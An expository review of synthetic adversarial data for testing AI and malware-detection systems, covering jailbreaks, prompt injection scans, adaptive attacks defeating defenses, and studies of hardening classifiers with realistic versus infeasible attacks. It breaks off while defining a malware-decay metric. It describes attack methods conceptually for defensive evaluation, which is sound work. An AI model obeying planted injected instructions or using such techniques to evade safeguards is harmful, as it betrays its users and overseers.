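# Realism and novelty in synthetic attack data for testing AI safety

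## What it means for a generated attack to be realistic or new

Synthetic adversarial data are attacks produced by a program or model rather than collected from real attackers. Developers and security researchers use them to test how easily an AI system breaks and to train it to break less often. Whoever builds an attack generator, the program or model that produces these attacks, has to decide whether it should imitate attacks already observed or explore ones that differ from them. Imitation may prepare a system only for the kinds of attacks used in the past, but the new attacks found through exploration may be ones that no real attacker ever tries.

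Evidence on this choice comes from work on four kinds of attack, which are defined in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. To evade a malware detector, an attacker alters a malicious program so that a classifier labels it harmless. The program must still work afterwards, which rules out many alterations that would otherwise fool the classifier. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of a model's training data. The damage appears only later, when the trained model makes errors, sometimes only on inputs that contain a trigger the attacker chose.

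A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get around the restrictions on a generative model's output, usually to obtain an answer that the developers trained the model to refuse. Prompt injection exploits the way applications combine untrusted text and trusted instructions in a single input. The attacker plants instructions in, say, a web page or an email, and a model that reads it on a user's behalf may carry them out. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a taxonomy of injection techniques, notes that the two categories overlap but neither contains the other, because jailbreaks are defined by their target, the model's safety training, and injections by their mechanism.

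### Why testers generate attacks, and what they do with them

Real attacks are scarce. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses from the public archive Common Crawl that confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million addresses. Competitions that invite people to attack a system yield far more material, but most of it does not work. Damianakis and Psounis report that only about 2% of the distinct submissions to two such contests achieved their objective.

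Companies keep other attacks private. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes an internal catalogue of injection attacks, which the Workspace team collects from its own testers, paid outside researchers and public disclosures. An attack that a defender first sees in the wild may also have done its harm already. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives this as the reason for an automated attacker, which is meant to find exploits in the company's browser agent so that staff can patch them before anyone else uses them. People could search for exploits by hand, but Google DeepMind (2025) calls that slow and inefficient when models change so fast.

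Generating text blindly doesn't solve the problem either. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of fifty tokens. Nearly all of them do nothing, so a generator needs some guide to where the working attacks are. The record of past attacks is the most readily available guide, which is much of the reason imitation is appealing.

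Testers can use generated attacks to measure a system's resistance, by running them and counting how often they work, or to harden the system, by training it to resist them. A measurement will be misleading if the attacks poorly represent the ones the system will face. Quite artificial attacks might still be good training material, though, if what the system learns from them carries over to other attacks. Testers can check whether it does by using held-out attacks, which they keep out of both training and generation.

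Google uses the same pool of synthetic attacks to train and test its defenses. The Workspace team expands each catalogued attack into synthetic variants and divides these into training and validation sets. It also uses the generated attacks in the simulations behind its reports of how effective its defenses are. Gavish does not say whether all the variants of an attack go into the same set. If they don't, a defense could score well on validation mostly by recognizing rewordings of attacks it trained on.

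The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of either attempts or test scenarios in which the attack achieves its goal. The two can differ greatly. If each attempt works 2% of the time and attempts are independent (a simplification, since they rarely are), an attacker allowed a hundred attempts per scenario succeeds at least once in about 87% of scenarios. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), which presents an automated attacker for prompt injection, therefore reports the share of scenarios as a function of the number of attempts allowed.

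A fixed set of attacks also leaves out adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to a particular system or defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gave an early demonstration, in which attacks built around the weaknesses of specific defenses got past seven of the nine that one machine-learning conference had accepted that year. The pattern has held for language models. In the *AUTOPI* paper, Damianakis and Psounis cite results in which adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve jailbreak and injection defenses. Most of the twelve had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that a defense has to hold against unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones, and that the people who propose it should try to break it themselves. They add that this is difficult and slow, so evaluations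 often fall short.

### Three senses of "realistic"

"Realistic" can refer to at least three properties of a generated attack, so two researchers who disagree about whether an attack is realistic may both be right.

One is feasibility, meaning that a real attacker could carry out the attack with the means assumed. These assumptions form the threat model, which states what the attacker knows, controls and wants. The same attack can be feasible under one threat model and impossible under another. For example, many published attacks on network intrusion detectors use the detector's gradients, the internal quantities that show how each small change to an input would affect the detector's output. The detector's developer can read these gradients, but an outsider can't. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that such attacks therefore have little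 practical relevance in that field.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, list what a threat model leaves unspecified for attacks that must alter a real object, such as a program file. The attack's designer should state which changes the attacker can make, which of the object's functions must survive them, and which routine clean-up steps, such as removing unused code, the attack must withstand. These requirements concern feasibility. Pierazzi and colleagues also ask that the result look plausible to a person who inspects it, a separate requirement discussed below.

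Representativeness is a form of realism that only a set of attacks can have. A set is representative if its mix of attacks matches the mix real attackers use. In the web scan by Khodayari and colleagues, 54 templates account for 95% of 15,387 injections, and 99% of the injections try to override the model's task directly. A test set that faithfully reproduced this mix would be representative, even though it would be rather monotonous.

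The real mix of attacks is also uncertain, partly because it depends on whether one counts pages or hosts. One template in the scan appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts, while another appeared on 1,019 pages across 1,018 hosts. The first is more common by page count, but the second is about five hundred times as common by host count. The search method may also have affected the results. The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases that earlier work associates with prompt injection, then checked the matches. Checking removes false alarms but can't recover injections that use none of the phrases, so some of that 99% may reflect how the researchers searched rather than the attacks themselves.

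The remaining sense is natural appearance, meaning that an attack looks like ordinary input and not like a test item. Pierazzi and colleagues note that this is hard to check automatically and that researchers have often had to ask human experts. It also depends on who sees the attack. About 70% of the injections in the web scan are in parts of the page that a browser never displays, so the people who wrote them did not need to make them look natural to a human reader. Natural appearance also matters to evaluators because, if every attack in a test shares some telltale feature, a system can score well by detecting that feature.

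An attack can easily have some of these properties without the others. An injection in a hidden page header is feasible and, judging by the scan, fairly typical, but anyone who saw it would find it odd.

### How new is new?

An attack's technique is how it works, as distinct from its wording and its goal. The least novel attacks reword a known attack without changing its technique. More novel attacks combine known techniques in a new way, and the most novel use a new technique.

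A hypothetical example shows the difference. An assistant summarizes recipes from a website that anyone can edit, and a prankster wants every summary to mention bananas. Every recorded prank so far is a command to the assistant. Some are in a foreign language, and others pose as notices from the site's owner. If the prankster rephrases one of these commands, only the wording is new. If the prankster writes a fake notice in the foreign language, and nobody has combined the two before, the combination is new. If the prankster writes no command but adds bananas to so many recipes that an honest summary can hardly leave them out, the method itself is new.

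Anyone who can edit the site could do all three pranks, so the last is as feasible as the first, though it resembles nothing observed. A new attack is therefore not necessarily less realistic. Exploration does give up representativeness, at least as measured against past attacks.

The same gap exists in real data. Google scanned several monthly versions of the Common Crawl archive and reported in April 2026 that most injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries or efforts to keep AI agents away. Security researchers had published methods for stealing data by injection in 2025, but the scan found no significant number of attacks that sophisticated. The scan started from popular signatures and did not cover the major social media sites.

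Most generated data probably sits in the lower two degrees of novelty. Rewording is easy and can make a dataset far larger without adding new ways for the attacks to work. Combining techniques allows much more variety. Damianakis and Psounis find that attacks usually combine several techniques, and the version of their taxonomy that the *AUTOPI* attacker uses has 34 techniques, which allows 561 pairs and 5,984 triples. Many of these would presumably fail or make no sense, but trying them doesn't require inventing a new technique.

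Whether an attack counts as a new technique depends on how finely the catalogue divides techniques. Those 34 techniques fall into six broad classes and split into 132 sub-techniques, so an attack may match no listed sub-technique but still belong to a known class. A claim that an attack is new should therefore say which catalogue it was compared with.

### A worked example

The numbers that follow are invented. Attackers use four techniques, A to D, against a system, and each technique has its own success rate per attempt.

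| Technique | Success rate | Share of observed attacks | Share if D grows to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 70% | 49.5% |
| B | 5% | 20% | 14.1% |
| C | 10% | 9% | 6.4% |
| D | 60% | 1% | 30% |
| Success rate of the whole mix | | 3.9% | 20.3% |

A tester who imitates the observed mix gets a success rate of 3.9%, with 1.4 points from A, 1.0 from B, 0.9 from C and 0.6 from D. On the same system, a tester who gives the techniques equal weight gets 19.25%, and one who looks only at the worst technique gets 60%.

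The 3.9% figure is the right forecast if future attackers use each technique as often as past attackers did. They have an obvious reason to shift toward D, which works thirty times as often as A. If D grows to 30% of attacks while the others keep their relative proportions, the rate rises to about 20.3%, even though the system hasn't changed. This is close to the equal-weights figure only by coincidence. Equal weighting doesn't describe any population of attackers, and its result depends on how the catalogue divides techniques. If D were split into two sub-techniques that each succeed 60% of the time, the average would become 27.4%.

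Another problem with imitation is that small samples can miss rare techniques. A tester who collects a hundred real attacks at random has a 37% chance of getting no example of D. A generator that learns only from a sample without D has no example of the technique that matters most to imitate.

The choice of measure also affects which weakness to prioritize in hardening. Suppose training could remove one weakness completely. Removing A lowers the success rate on the observed mix from 3.9% to 2.5%, while removing D lowers it only to 3.3%. But removing D lowers the success rate of the worst technique from 60% to 10%, while removing A leaves it at 60%. A team that picks its training data by the observed mix would therefore fix A, a team that picks by the worst case would fix D, and each could justify its choice by its own measure.

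The worst case allows a general statement. Write *R* for the survival rate against a technique, the share of attacks the system withstands, so that *R* is 98% for A and 40% for D. Let *T* be all the techniques open to attackers and *S* the ones that the test includes. Then

$$\min_{t \in S} R_t \;\ge\; \min_{t \in T} R_t$$

because adding members to a set can lower its minimum or leave it alone, and can never raise it. Test only A, B and C, and the worst survival rate is 90%; the true one is 40%. By this measure an omission can only flatter the system. Damianakis and Psounis use the inequality in the *AUTOPI* paper, for classes of techniques and a best-effort attacker, to argue that evaluators should report how many techniques an attack set exercises.

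In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts per scenario. When the testers restricted the attacker to one technique, in which planted text mimics the structure of a conversation, the model withstood it in only 36%. The unrestricted attacker had evidently not exhausted that technique, so a test that allows a technique may not exercise it thoroughly.

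The inequality holds for the minimum but not for averages. In the example, leaving out technique A, which is common but weak, raises the average success rate from 3.9% to 8.3% and makes the system look worse. The formula also doesn't give the size of the error, because nobody has a complete list for *T*.

### Failures no attacker would cause

The formula assumes that everything in *S* also belongs to *T*, but an exploring generator can break this assumption. If the test includes an attack that no real attacker could carry out, or that would gain an attacker nothing, the lowest survival rate in the test may fall below the true lowest rate, making the system look weaker than it is.

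Published attacks can be unrealistic even when they are described as practical or "real-world". *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks described this way and looks for faults such as threat models in which the adversary has to pass up an easier route to the same goal, or in which a successful attack would not give the adversary what they want. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue more broadly that actual attackers use simple tactics and that practitioners have therefore put little priority on the defenses researchers build. Stating a threat model does not make an attack realistic. As *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) observes, a threat model describes a hypothetical attacker, who may have no bearing on the attackers who exist.

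Some testers knowingly accept this error. The *AUTOPI* attacker can see the user's task and try hundreds of times, with no penalty for being caught. Damianakis and Psounis call this deliberately permissive and state that their figures do not estimate real-world risk. They want to know whether any technique still breaks a model that resists the standard attacks. A permissive threat model seems defensible for that purpose, though it would be a bad basis for predicting near-term incidents.

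The judgment that no attacker would do something can also become outdated, because it usually rests on cost, and costs change. Google found 32% more malicious injections in the February 2026 version of the archive than in the November 2025 version, and expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication as AI agents become more valuable targets and attackers automate their work. Apruzzese and colleagues ask for precise threat models driven by cost. A tester who records an attack's cost can at least set the attack aside and return to it when the cost falls.

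## Training classifiers on attacks that could not occur

Attacks that nobody could carry out are usually much easier to generate than feasible ones, so hardening a classifier on them would save a lot of work if it also protected against feasible attacks. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. They hardened some classifiers on unrealistic attacks and others on realistic ones, then ran realistic attacks against both. Hardening on unrealistic attacks gave full protection in one domain, partial protection in another and none in the third.

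### Feature space and problem space

A malware detector usually works on a list of numbers computed from a program file. These numbers, called features, record things like how often each byte value occurs or how many outside functions the program imports. The problem space is the set of actual objects, here program files, and the feature space is the set of possible lists of numbers. A problem-space attack changes the program, which changes its features, while a feature-space attack changes the numbers directly, whether or not any program has those features.

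Attacks that alter a classifier's input features often produce combinations of values that no real input could have. Dyrmishi and colleagues give an example from network traffic, where a detector may record the number of connections, the bytes per connection and the total bytes. Ten connections of 200 bytes each make 2,000 bytes, so an attack that lowers the total to 1,500 without changing the other two features describes traffic that can't exist.

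Feature-space attacks that obey rules of this kind are called constrained attacks. An example that obeys the rules is guaranteed to be feasible only if the rules are complete. The rules for network traffic may be close to complete, but nobody has a full list for programs, so an example can satisfy every known rule without matching any program that runs.

Changing a real object has the opposite difficulty, because the attacker can't control the features exactly. Someone who adds a function call to a program must also supply valid parameters and whatever code the call depends on, and these additions alter other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call the extra changes side-effect features. If *x* is the original list of features, *δ* the change the attacker wants and *η* the side effects, the altered program ends up at

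$$x' = x + \delta + \eta$$

The side effects can help or hurt the attack. For software, the attacker generally cannot calculate them in advance, so they have to make the change and see what happens. They also have to check that the program still does its job, and they do this by running tests because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack does. Every program has a list of features, so if a program fools the classifier, its list of features does too. A feature-space attack guarantees a problem-space attack if the attacker can set every feature at will, as with the pixels of an image, but not in general.

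Training a classifier on infeasible attacks may not protect it from real ones, even though this theorem implies that removing every attack in the feature space would also remove every attack in the problem space. Training uses a limited number of examples and usually limits how far each can differ from the original. Real altered programs may lie beyond that limit, or in a region the examples never reach, so the training may not affect them.

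An Android attack in the same paper shows that this can happen to a published defense. The attack adds code from harmless apps to malicious ones. It evaded both a well-known detector and a hardened version designed to rely on more features, so that an attacker would have to change more of them. Generating an evasive app took a few minutes on average.

A few minutes per program matters more to a defender, who needs thousands of training examples, than to an attacker, who may need only one working program. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long to generate as unrealistic ones. The gap was smallest for text, at 0.57 seconds against 0.15, and largest for Windows malware, at 45.3 seconds against 0.002. At those speeds, generating 1,500 malware examples takes about nineteen hours if they are realistic and three seconds if they are not.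 These times exclude the work of designing the attack and building an isolated machine on which to run live malware safely.

### Text, botnets and malware

The text experiments used a small language model to classify film reviews, tweets and news articles. The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, changes characters inside words. The realistic attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, replace words with synonyms. The researchers hardened one copy of the model on DeepWordBug and another on TextFooler, then tested both against TextFooler and against PWWS, which neither copy had been hardened on.

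In the text experiments, DeepWordBug counts as "unrealistic" because its output looks odd and routine clean-up destroys it. An automatic proofreader filtered out 87.4% of its successful examples, against 7.31% of TextFooler's. These attacks are still feasible, since anyone can type a misspelled word, so only the other two domains involve attacks that couldn't occur.

The table shows robust accuracy, the percentage of attacks that the classifier still labels correctly. The column labels "unrealistic" and "realistic" are the researchers' own.

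| Data | Test attack | No hardening | Hardened on unrealistic attacks | Hardened on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | TextFooler | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| | PWWS | 12.22 | 19.57 | 27.51 |
| Tweets (Tweet Offensive) | TextFooler | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
| | PWWS | 18.45 | 28.01 | 44.95 |
| News (AG News) | TextFooler | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |
| | PWWS | 32.37 | 39.87 | 45.72 |
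| Botnet Neris | FENCE | 0.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet Rbot | FENCE | 84.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet Virut | FENCE | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25 | 75.35 to 76.83 | 95.24 |

Training on misspellings helped in all six text comparisons, but training on synonyms helped more. For film reviews attacked with PWWS, misspellings gave about half the improvement that synonyms did. None of the hardened text models was robust, since even the best mislabeled more than half of the attacks.

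In the botnet experiments, a neural network had to distinguish the traffic of networks of hijacked computers from normal traffic. The infeasible attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that repeatedly adjusts the features in the direction that most misleads the classifier. None of its examples satisfied the known constraints on traffic. The feasible attack, FENCE, also follows gradients but adjusts related features together, and all of its examples satisfied the constraints.

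Both kinds of training raised accuracy to 100% on all three botnets. (The paper's discussion gives 99.70% for the infeasible kind, a negligible difference.) Most of the evidence comes from Neris, where accuracy rose from zero. On the other two, the unhardened detector already withstood most attacks. The Rbot detector was also poor to begin with, scoring 63.52 at separating botnet from normal traffic on a scale where chance is 50 and perfection is 100.

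Training on infeasible examples also reduced ordinary detection less. On Virut, the same score fell from 79.96 to 78.75 after training on infeasible PGD examples, and to 71.91 after training on feasible FENCE examples. A defender of this system who made the effort to generate feasible examples would have got a worse detector, at least against this test attack.

For Windows malware, the researchers used a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, with 24,222 features. The feasible attack, AIMED, alters program files and runs each result to check that it still works. The three infeasible attacks were PGD, MoEvA2, and MoEvA2 without its rules. MoEvA2 searches for misleading features by a process modeled on evolution, and its rules are drawn from the structure of program files.

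Training on AIMED raised accuracy by 19 points. Training on the infeasible attacks made no noticeable difference. PGD raised accuracy by 0.58 points, or about six programs in a test set of roughly a thousand, and detectors trained on the two versions of MoEvA2 scored slightly below the unhardened detector.

MoEvA2's results show that partial realism can take much longer to produce and still bring no benefit. All of its examples satisfied the rules the researchers had identified, but each took 36 seconds to generate, nearly as long as AIMED took to generate a working program. MoEvA2 was no better for hardening than PGD, whose examples satisfied none of the rules and took two thousandths of a second each.

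Generating more unrealistic examples didn't help either. In the malware case, increasing the number from 1,500 to 6,000 left accuracy flat. In the text case, even twenty rounds of fine-tuning on misspellings didn't match five rounds with TextFooler. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if a small number of unrealistic examples brings no improvement, generating more never will. A fourfold increase can't establish that, but the claim is plausible for a generator that keeps producing similar examples.

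### Direction and distance

Training on impossible traffic protected a botnet detector, but training on impossible programs did not protect a malware detector. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that unrealistic examples help when they change the features in the same direction as realistic ones, and by about the same amount.

They measure direction by cosine similarity. For two changes *u* and *v*, each a list of numbers,

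$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

where the numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. The result is 1 if the changes point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Their measure of distance is a ratio that they call aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{\text{distance from the original to the attack}}{\text{distance from the original to the nearest example of the target class}}$$

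The target class is the label the attacker wants, such as "harmless". The nearest example in that class must be one the classifier already labels correctly. Dividing by the distance to that example makes different domains comparable. An aggressiveness of 1 means that the attack moved the malicious program by a distance equal to its original distance from the nearest harmless program.

Suppose a detector has only two features, and the nearest harmless program is 10 units away. A feasible attack changes the features by (3, 4), a distance of 5, so its aggressiveness is 0.5. An infeasible attack changes them by (0.4, 0.3), a distance of 0.5, so its aggressiveness is only 0.05, although its direction is almost the same (cosine similarity 0.96). A classifier could learn to resist the infeasible attack and still fail against the feasible one because the feasible change is ten times larger.

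These are the means in the study. It gives no such figures for the news articles, which fall into more than two classes.

| Data | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, unrealistic | Aggressiveness, realistic | Protection from unrealistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Partial |
| Tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Partial |
| Botnet Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | Full |
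| Botnet Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Full |
| Botnet Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | Full |
| Windows malware | 0.39 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 42.26 | None |

Malware differs from the others on both measures, as the explanation requires. But the explanation doesn't account for the difference between text and botnets. The two text attacks match closely in direction and almost exactly in distance, yet the protection was only partial. On Neris and Virut, the feasible attack went about four times as far as the infeasible one, yet the protection was complete. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the botnet attacks as similarly aggressive because the absolute differences are small, at most 0.41, but they define the measure as a ratio, and a fourfold difference seems hard to call similar.

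Other observations in the paper fill part of the gap. In the text case, the synonym attacks spread over a wider region than the misspellings did. For positive film reviews, one measure of this spread was 71.7% higher for TextFooler. Two sets of attacks can have the same average direction and distance while one covers a much wider region, and a classifier trained on the narrower set would then stay weak in the areas that only the wider set covers. In the botnet case, both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, a count of the bytes sent through one network port. PGD altered every feature it was allowed to and FENCE only a few, but both apparently relied mainly on one shared weakness, so training that removed it would stop either attack.

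The paper's malware table lists a standard deviation of 629.34 for MoEvA2's aggressiveness, which has a mean of 0.02, and a standard deviation of zero for AIMED's, which has a mean of 42.26. The larger standard deviation probably belongs to AIMED. If so, a few extreme programs account for much of AIMED's mean, and the typical AIMED program may be far less aggressive.

The similarity of 0.39 is also odd because all three infeasible attacks have this mean and the same standard deviation, although PGD changes almost every feature and MoEvA2 only a small group. The researchers may have compared the altered feature lists instead of the changes; their wording doesn't rule this out. The infeasible changes are so small that all three lists would be nearly identical to the original, and so about equally similar to AIMED's, which means 0.39 wouldn't measure the direction of the changes.

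The malware experiments also confounded feasibility with distance. The infeasible attacks could move the features by at most 0.1, because that was enough to fool a classifier and PGD went no further when allowed to. AIMED's feasible attacks moved them much further. The study never tried infeasible examples that moved as far as AIMED's, so its malware result can't separate the effect of infeasibility from that of smaller changes.

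The domains also differed in other ways. The text model trained on fresh attacks after one ordinary round, the botnet model trained on fresh attacks throughout, and the malware model retrained once on a fixed set. PGD needs gradients, which a random forest doesn't have, so the researchers computed its malware examples on a separate neural network and hoped they would also work against the forest. Any of these differences could have contributed to the failure on malware. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) similarly criticize earlier studies for examining factors such as realism in isolation. They built a framework for evaluating data, features, classifier and training settings together.

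Direction and distance are still worth measuring before running nineteen hours of malware generation. They seem better suited to ruling out a faster generator than to approving one. If the similarity is near zero or the distance is a thousand times too short, training on the generator's output is unlikely to help, but good values on both didn't guarantee full protection in the text experiments.

### When the training attack is also the test attack

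The malware result has a more basic limitation. AIMED generated both the feasible training examples and the test attacks, and only the detector that did well was trained on AIMED's examples. The 19-point improvement therefore shows the value of training on the attack used in the test, but it doesn't show that training on feasible examples protects against feasible attacks in general.

The detector may have learned to recognize AIMED's edits. AIMED changed the same 266 features in every example, as one would expect if the same few kinds of edit always have the same side effects. A random forest could use those features to identify programs altered by AIMED. That would help against an attacker who uses AIMED, but perhaps not against one who alters programs some other way. The study tested no second malware attack, so its results don't show how much of the improvement comes from recognizing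 AIMED's edits.

The botnet case has the same gap, since FENCE was the only test attack. The gap matters less for the comparison there, because the PGD-trained detector resisted FENCE without having trained on it.

Only the text experiments included a second realistic attack, which allows a rough estimate of how much a model gains from being tested on the same attack it trained on. When the test attack was TextFooler, training on misspellings gave 12% to 31% of the improvement that training on TextFooler gave. When the test attack was PWWS, which neither model had trained on, the share rose to 36% to 56%. So part of TextFooler's apparent advantage came from its also being the test attack. Training on TextFooler still helped more against PWWS, and the difference remained large on the tweets.

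The paper summarizes its text results by reporting that unrealistic hardening left models up to 16.94% less robust. That figure is the difference in percentage points on the tweets under PWWS. Under TextFooler, the difference was 24.01 points. The smaller figure is fairer because PWWS was the held-out attack, although the paper doesn't give that as its reason for reporting it.

PWWS and TextFooler both replace words with synonyms, however, and differ mainly in how they choose the words. Dyrmishi and colleagues infer that protection from one realistic attack generalizes to others, but their evidence covers only two attacks that make the same kind of change. It doesn't show whether protection extends to an attack that rearranges the sentence, for example.

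The closest later test of the malware finding has a similar limit, though its test attacker is stronger. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) studied a component of a commercial antivirus product that classifies reports of what a program does in an isolated environment, such as which files it opens. They worked out which changes to a report an attacker could cause by modifying the program. An attacker could add entries of any kind and replace most kinds, but the researchers ruled out removing entries because that would require rewriting the source code. They then trained an automated agent to evade the classifier using only the permitted changes, retrained the classifier on the agent's successes and failures, and repeated the cycle fifteen times.

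For comparison, they hardened another copy with gradient-based attacks that ignored these limits. With up to 1,000 changes per report, 73.8% of attack attempts succeeded against the original classifier, 72.2% after gradient-based training, and 0% after training on feasible attacks. With up to 2,000 changes, the figures were 80.2%, 71.8% and 1.6%. The pattern was the same for a version of the classifier that sorts programs into malware families, with success rates of at least 99.5% except after training on feasible attacks.

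For the final test, the researchers trained a new agent from scratch against each hardened classifier, on held-out programs. The test attack was therefore adaptive, but the new agent had the same list of permitted changes as the agent used in training. The zero result means that the classifier resists attackers limited to those changes. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues state their guarantee in those terms, so it does not cover an attacker who finds a change missing from the list.

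Their training examples weren't working malware, either. Building and running a real program for every change would have taken about seven years on their equipment, so they edited the reports directly, which took 45 hours, and checked a few cases on real programs. They point out that this favors defenders, who need only the features a working program would have, while attackers need a program that runs.

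Rules alone can't explain the success, because MoEvA2 also edited features under rules and failed. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues derived the permitted edits from what an attacker can do, whereas the MoEvA2 rules allowed every edit except some known to be impossible. The test attacker in the antivirus study also made exactly the edits used in training, which can only have helped.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues recommend that defenders train on all the changes an attacker could make and only those. Their results support "all" better than "only". They cite earlier findings that training on unrealistic attacks can make a model more vulnerable, but in their own experiments it left the attacks' success rate the same or slightly lower. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that training on infeasible examples lost at most 0.9 points on malware and was the better choice for botnets. In these two studies,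 the main drawback of infeasible examples was that they might give the defender false confidence without making the model more robust.

Even a detector hardened on every change that is feasible today would need updating as malware evolves. *REPLICANT* (2026), which generates attacks to harden malware detectors, finds that adversarial training alone isn't sufficient.

### What attackers were seen to do

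The attacks these studies treat as realistic are feasible, but not necessarily representative. FENCE produces traffic that could exist, but it finds that traffic by following the detector's gradients, which an outside attacker couldn't do. This may also partly explain why training on PGD attacks protected so well against FENCE, since PGD follows gradients too. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* argues that the most practical attacks on network detectors are simple blind changes, which don't require knowing the model or being able to query it. The botnet experiments didn't include any such attacks.

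Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents for evidence of real attackers who use gradients and found none. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages, which were passed to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that have been known for decades.

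The sample used by Apruzzese and colleagues contains only pages the detector was unsure about. An attacker with access to gradients could aim for a page that the detector confidently labels harmless, and the experts would never have seen such a page. Incident databases have the same weakness because they can include only attacks that somebody noticed. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and say they can't yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

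They also examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners were the last to submit, and the third-placed team was the first. Research papers usually count only queries, which leaves out the extra human time the winners may have spent to use fewer of them.

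Weaknesses found with gradients may still be relevant. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the objection that real attackers don't use gradients by arguing that an attacker could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. Gradients would then mostly save time. If so, a defender can use them to find a weakness before a slower attacker does, provided the attacker could make the same changes.

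Dyrmishi and colleagues propose a way to produce such examples quickly. They would collect realistic attacks, either from past attempts or from an existing generator, and steer a fast unrealistic generator toward the same directions and distances in feature space. Because this method would imitate the collected attacks, the range of its examples would depend on the collection. If the phishing pages are any guide, past attempts would consist largely of old tricks, while attacks from a generator like AIMED would contain the edits its designers had thought of.

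## Malware detectors tested on later and generated malware

Malware samples are dated, so researchers can check directly how well past attacks prepare a detector for later ones. They train the detector on samples from before a certain date and test it on samples from after. A generator that perfectly imitated the earlier samples would only add more training data of the same kind, so the test also gives a rough idea of how much imitated samples can help a detector recognize later attacks.

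### Tests that leak the future

Malware researchers have widely used cross-validation. They shuffle all their samples, divide them into, say, ten parts, and test a detector on each part after training it on the other nine. Shuffling is a problem because malware changes over time. Malware comes in families, groups of programs that share code and behave alike, and after shuffling, nearly every family has members in both the training data and the test data. The detector is therefore trained on close relatives of the samples it is tested on, some of them newer than those samples. In real use, there are no examples of a new family to train on until someone finds its first member.

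*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much malware detectors' scores drop on later apps, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags). DREBIN's score fell from 0.91 with cross-validation to 0.58 when it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. MaMaDroid's fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

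Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a fair test. First, every training sample must be older than every test sample. Second, malicious and harmless test samples must come from the same period, because otherwise a detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones, for instance by the Android functions they call. Breaking this rule raised the two detectors' scores to 0.77 and 0.65. Third, the test must contain a realistic share of malware, which the researchers put at about 10% for Android. With 90% malware in both training and testing, the detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96 on later apps, and their decline over time seemed to disappear. Those scores mean very little, because a detector that called every app malicious would score 0.95 on the same mix.

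The rule about age depends on accurate dates. Raff and Kapoor (2026) examined 2.9 million Windows programs in *Trouble With Time* and found that the compilation date stored in a program is often wrong, about as often in harmless programs as in malicious ones. Researchers therefore usually use the date someone first submitted the file to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about seventy antivirus products. That date shows only that the file existed by then. Raff and Kapoor cite an earlier finding that antivirus companies may see a sample 100 days before VirusTotal does, so some of the "later" malware in a test may have existed before the cut-off.

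### Area Under Time

A single score for two years of test data hides how fast a detector decays. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore score each month separately and combine the results into a measure they call Area Under Time:

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{s_1}{2} + s_2 + s_3 + \dots + s_{N-1} + \frac{s_N}{2}\right)$$

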